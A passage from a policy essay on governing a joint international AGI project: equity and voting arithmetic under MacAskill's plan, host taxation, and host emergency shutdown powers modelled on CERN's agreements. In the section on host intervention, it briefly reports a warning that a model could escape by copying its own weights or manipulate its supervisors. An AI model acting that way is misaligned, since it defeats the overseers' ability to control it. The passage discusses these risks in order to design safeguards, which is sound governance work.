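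A host can also take much of the company's value through taxes. Most tax revenue from the company would normally go to its home country, and Bostrom counts this as a reason for other governments to prefer a joint project. A pledge against "confiscatory" taxes would leave room for dispute over which rates are confiscatory. Britain's 75% tax on North Sea oil was not a nationalization, but the oil companies had invested when the rate was much lower.

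Finally, people without savings couldn't buy shares, and would have little reason to defend the company. Bostrom compares ownership using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's stocks, and 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. His company would be somewhat less unequal than a national project, but both figures are very high. He acknowledges that people who felt left out might resent a private AGI company. Such resentment would make nationalization more popular.

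The company model is a reasonable fallback if governments can't agree on a joint project in time. Bostrom suggests a treaty could strengthen the company's position later. But the other countries should not wait too long for one, because once the company had built AGI, the host would have little reason to give up its power over the company.

### A host that can win by voting

MacAskill wants to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence, but under his plan the United States might get that control without seizing anything. The plan divides the project's equity and the votes that come with it as follows.

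| Holder | Share of equity | Votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing, meaning those that follow the project's rules on frontier training | 10% | Unclear |
| Non-founding members, who buy in stages | 23% | Countries only |

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Under the draft treaty, major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These include choosing the company that develops the AGI, limiting the goals the company may give the AI, deploying models, releasing weights and amending the treaty.

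The two-thirds rule is weaker than it looks because companies and individuals can buy equity but can't vote. If they bought all 23%, only 77% of the equity would have votes, and the United States would hold 52/77 of them, or 67.5%, just above two-thirds. If they bought 22%, it would hold exactly two-thirds.

If the 10% for countries in good standing also has no votes, the United States would have two-thirds of the votes once companies and individuals owned 12%, and 77.6% if they bought all 23%.

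The United States might start above the limit. Non-founding members would buy their equity gradually, to pay for successive training runs. If unsold equity has no votes, as is normal for a company's unissued shares, the American share of votes on the first day would also be at least 67.5%. It would fall only as other countries bought in. Companies might buy most of the equity instead, because few governments could easily find 23% of the $1 trillion that MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost by the end of the decade.

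As a second safeguard, MacAskill's summary of the plan also requires two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision. The United States would have to persuade five others, however many votes it had. The draft treaty leaves this rule out. Under the draft, a United States with 67.5% of the votes could amend the treaty by itself. It could also drop the proposed rule against making the AI loyal to a single country.

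Restoring the second safeguard would fix most of this, but the United States could still veto any enforcement action against itself. Enforcing the project's agreements is a major decision, and the other members can never have more than 48% of the votes. A member accused of breaking the agreement should not vote on its own case. The treaty could also require two-thirds of all equity, including equity without votes, so that sales to companies wouldn't strengthen the United States.

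Giving the United States less power would give it more reason to seize the project, because it would be less able to get its way by voting. It might accept a gradual transfer of power more easily. Intelsat started under American domination and gave other countries more influence over time, as Bostrom notes. But an AGI project might finish its most important model while the United States still dominates it, and MacAskill's interim treaty could last until five years after the model is finished.

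A host can also impose its will on a project without going through the board, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) discusses a broader use of the Defense Production Act, in which the US government might use its powers over contracts and supplies to claim so much compute that nobody else could train a frontier model. Companies' legal ownership would not change, but the practical result could resemble nationalization. Whether the government could do this without Congress or the courts is disputed.

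### Should the host be able to step in?

A host government may also be the only body able to stop a disaster. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that even before its training is complete, a powerful model could escape by copying its own weights to outside computers, or manipulate the people supervising it. A director could also use the model to gain power and, if given full immunity, refuse to let the police in.

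The other members' shut-off switches might be too slow, especially if the chips' licences had several days left, while local officials could cut the power and arrest people within an hour. Strong immunities would also make spies harder to catch. Bostrom asks how a CERN-style project could prevent espionage if its staff came from all over the world and had diplomatic protection.

A right to enter the site in an emergency would also help a host government that wanted to seize the project to gain dominance. If the host announced that the model was escaping and sent in troops, the other members would struggle to tell whether the emergency was real, and they would have no time to check. A more capable model makes this problem worse, because a real emergency becomes more plausible and the host has more to gain from faking one.

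However, the host needs to turn the machines off to contain a dangerous model, whereas it would have to keep them running or take the weights to dominate other countries. The treaty could therefore let the host shut the project down but not run it or remove the weights.

CERN has accepted something similar. In September 2010, it asked its council to approve a radiation safety agreement with France and Switzerland (CERN, 2010). The agreement took effect a year later. CERN remains responsible for running its machines and writes its own safety rules, which the hosts compare with their national standards. CERN and the hosts agree on a yearly programme of inspections, with extra visits if necessary, and CERN must report significant incidents immediately. If a host fears for its security, it may ask CERN to suspend operations, in which case CERN's own staff would turn the machines off. The host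 may also take any "appropriate measures" that its main agreement with CERN allows.

Another agreement gives the hosts more direct power in emergencies. The United Nations' *Agreement between the Swiss Federal Council, the Government of the French Republic* (2016) lets French and Swiss emergency crews enter CERN without asking after a fire, serious accident or similar event, if they must act at once to protect people or the host's security. It treats the director-general as having already consented. CERN normally commands the operation, but a host can take over if it believes its security is in danger, or for any other reason if it tells CERN immediately. The host must consult CERN about its methods, and CERN must make its expertise and facilities available.

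These terms suit a physics laboratory. According to the French Senate, CERN has its own 57 firefighters and medical staff, who handle nearly all its emergencies. French fire crews came to the site about five times a year. In 2017, they came three times to help with fires and once to clean up pollution.

The same terms would be reckless for an AI project. The host could declare an emergency, take command and require the staff to make the model available. The agreement doesn't limit how long the host can stay in command. A dispute would go first to the president of CERN's council and then to an arbitrator, which could take far too long.

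### Can a stop become a takeover?

The host of an AI project can usually stop it by cutting the electricity, whatever the treaty allows. The members therefore lose little by making this legal in a real emergency, and they can attach conditions in return. The host could first order the staff to shut the project down. If they refused, the host could cut the power with an emergency switch outside the fence, without sending anyone in.

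The members would also have to prevent the host from restarting the machines on its own. The chips in Petrie's design could prevent this because they need new licences to restart. The host would also need the members to release the key to the weights again. If both protections worked, any host could shut down its site on its own but would need the members' joint approval to restart it.

Officials might still have to enter if the site had its own generators or if people inside were in danger. Project staff from at least two other countries could go with them and make sure nobody removed a storage drive. If the police needed a drive as evidence, they could hand it to another member for safekeeping, much as French police at CERN must hand over evidence they collect on the Swiss side.

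All members should hear about an emergency at the same time, so that the host can't control what the others are told. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests learning from CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A joint project could send each warning to every member's capital at once. Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends letting technical staff start an emergency pause themselves. If they could do so safely, the host would seldom need to step in.

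The host could still use a stop to coerce the board by keeping the power off until its demands were met. To limit this, the treaty could make a stop expire after three days unless an independent panel confirmed the danger. A host that ignored the panel could forfeit money it had deposited abroad. The forfeiture wouldn't restore power, but the project could continue at its other sites if they had enough spare capacity.

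None of this would help if the host had already copied the readable weights. It could then shut down the project's site and run the model on its own chips, so the shutdown would hurt only its partners. A small host with few other chips would find this difficult, but the United States could do it easily. Giving the United States a right to stop the project is therefore safer if the right covers only the American site and the other members have enough chips elsewhere to carry on.
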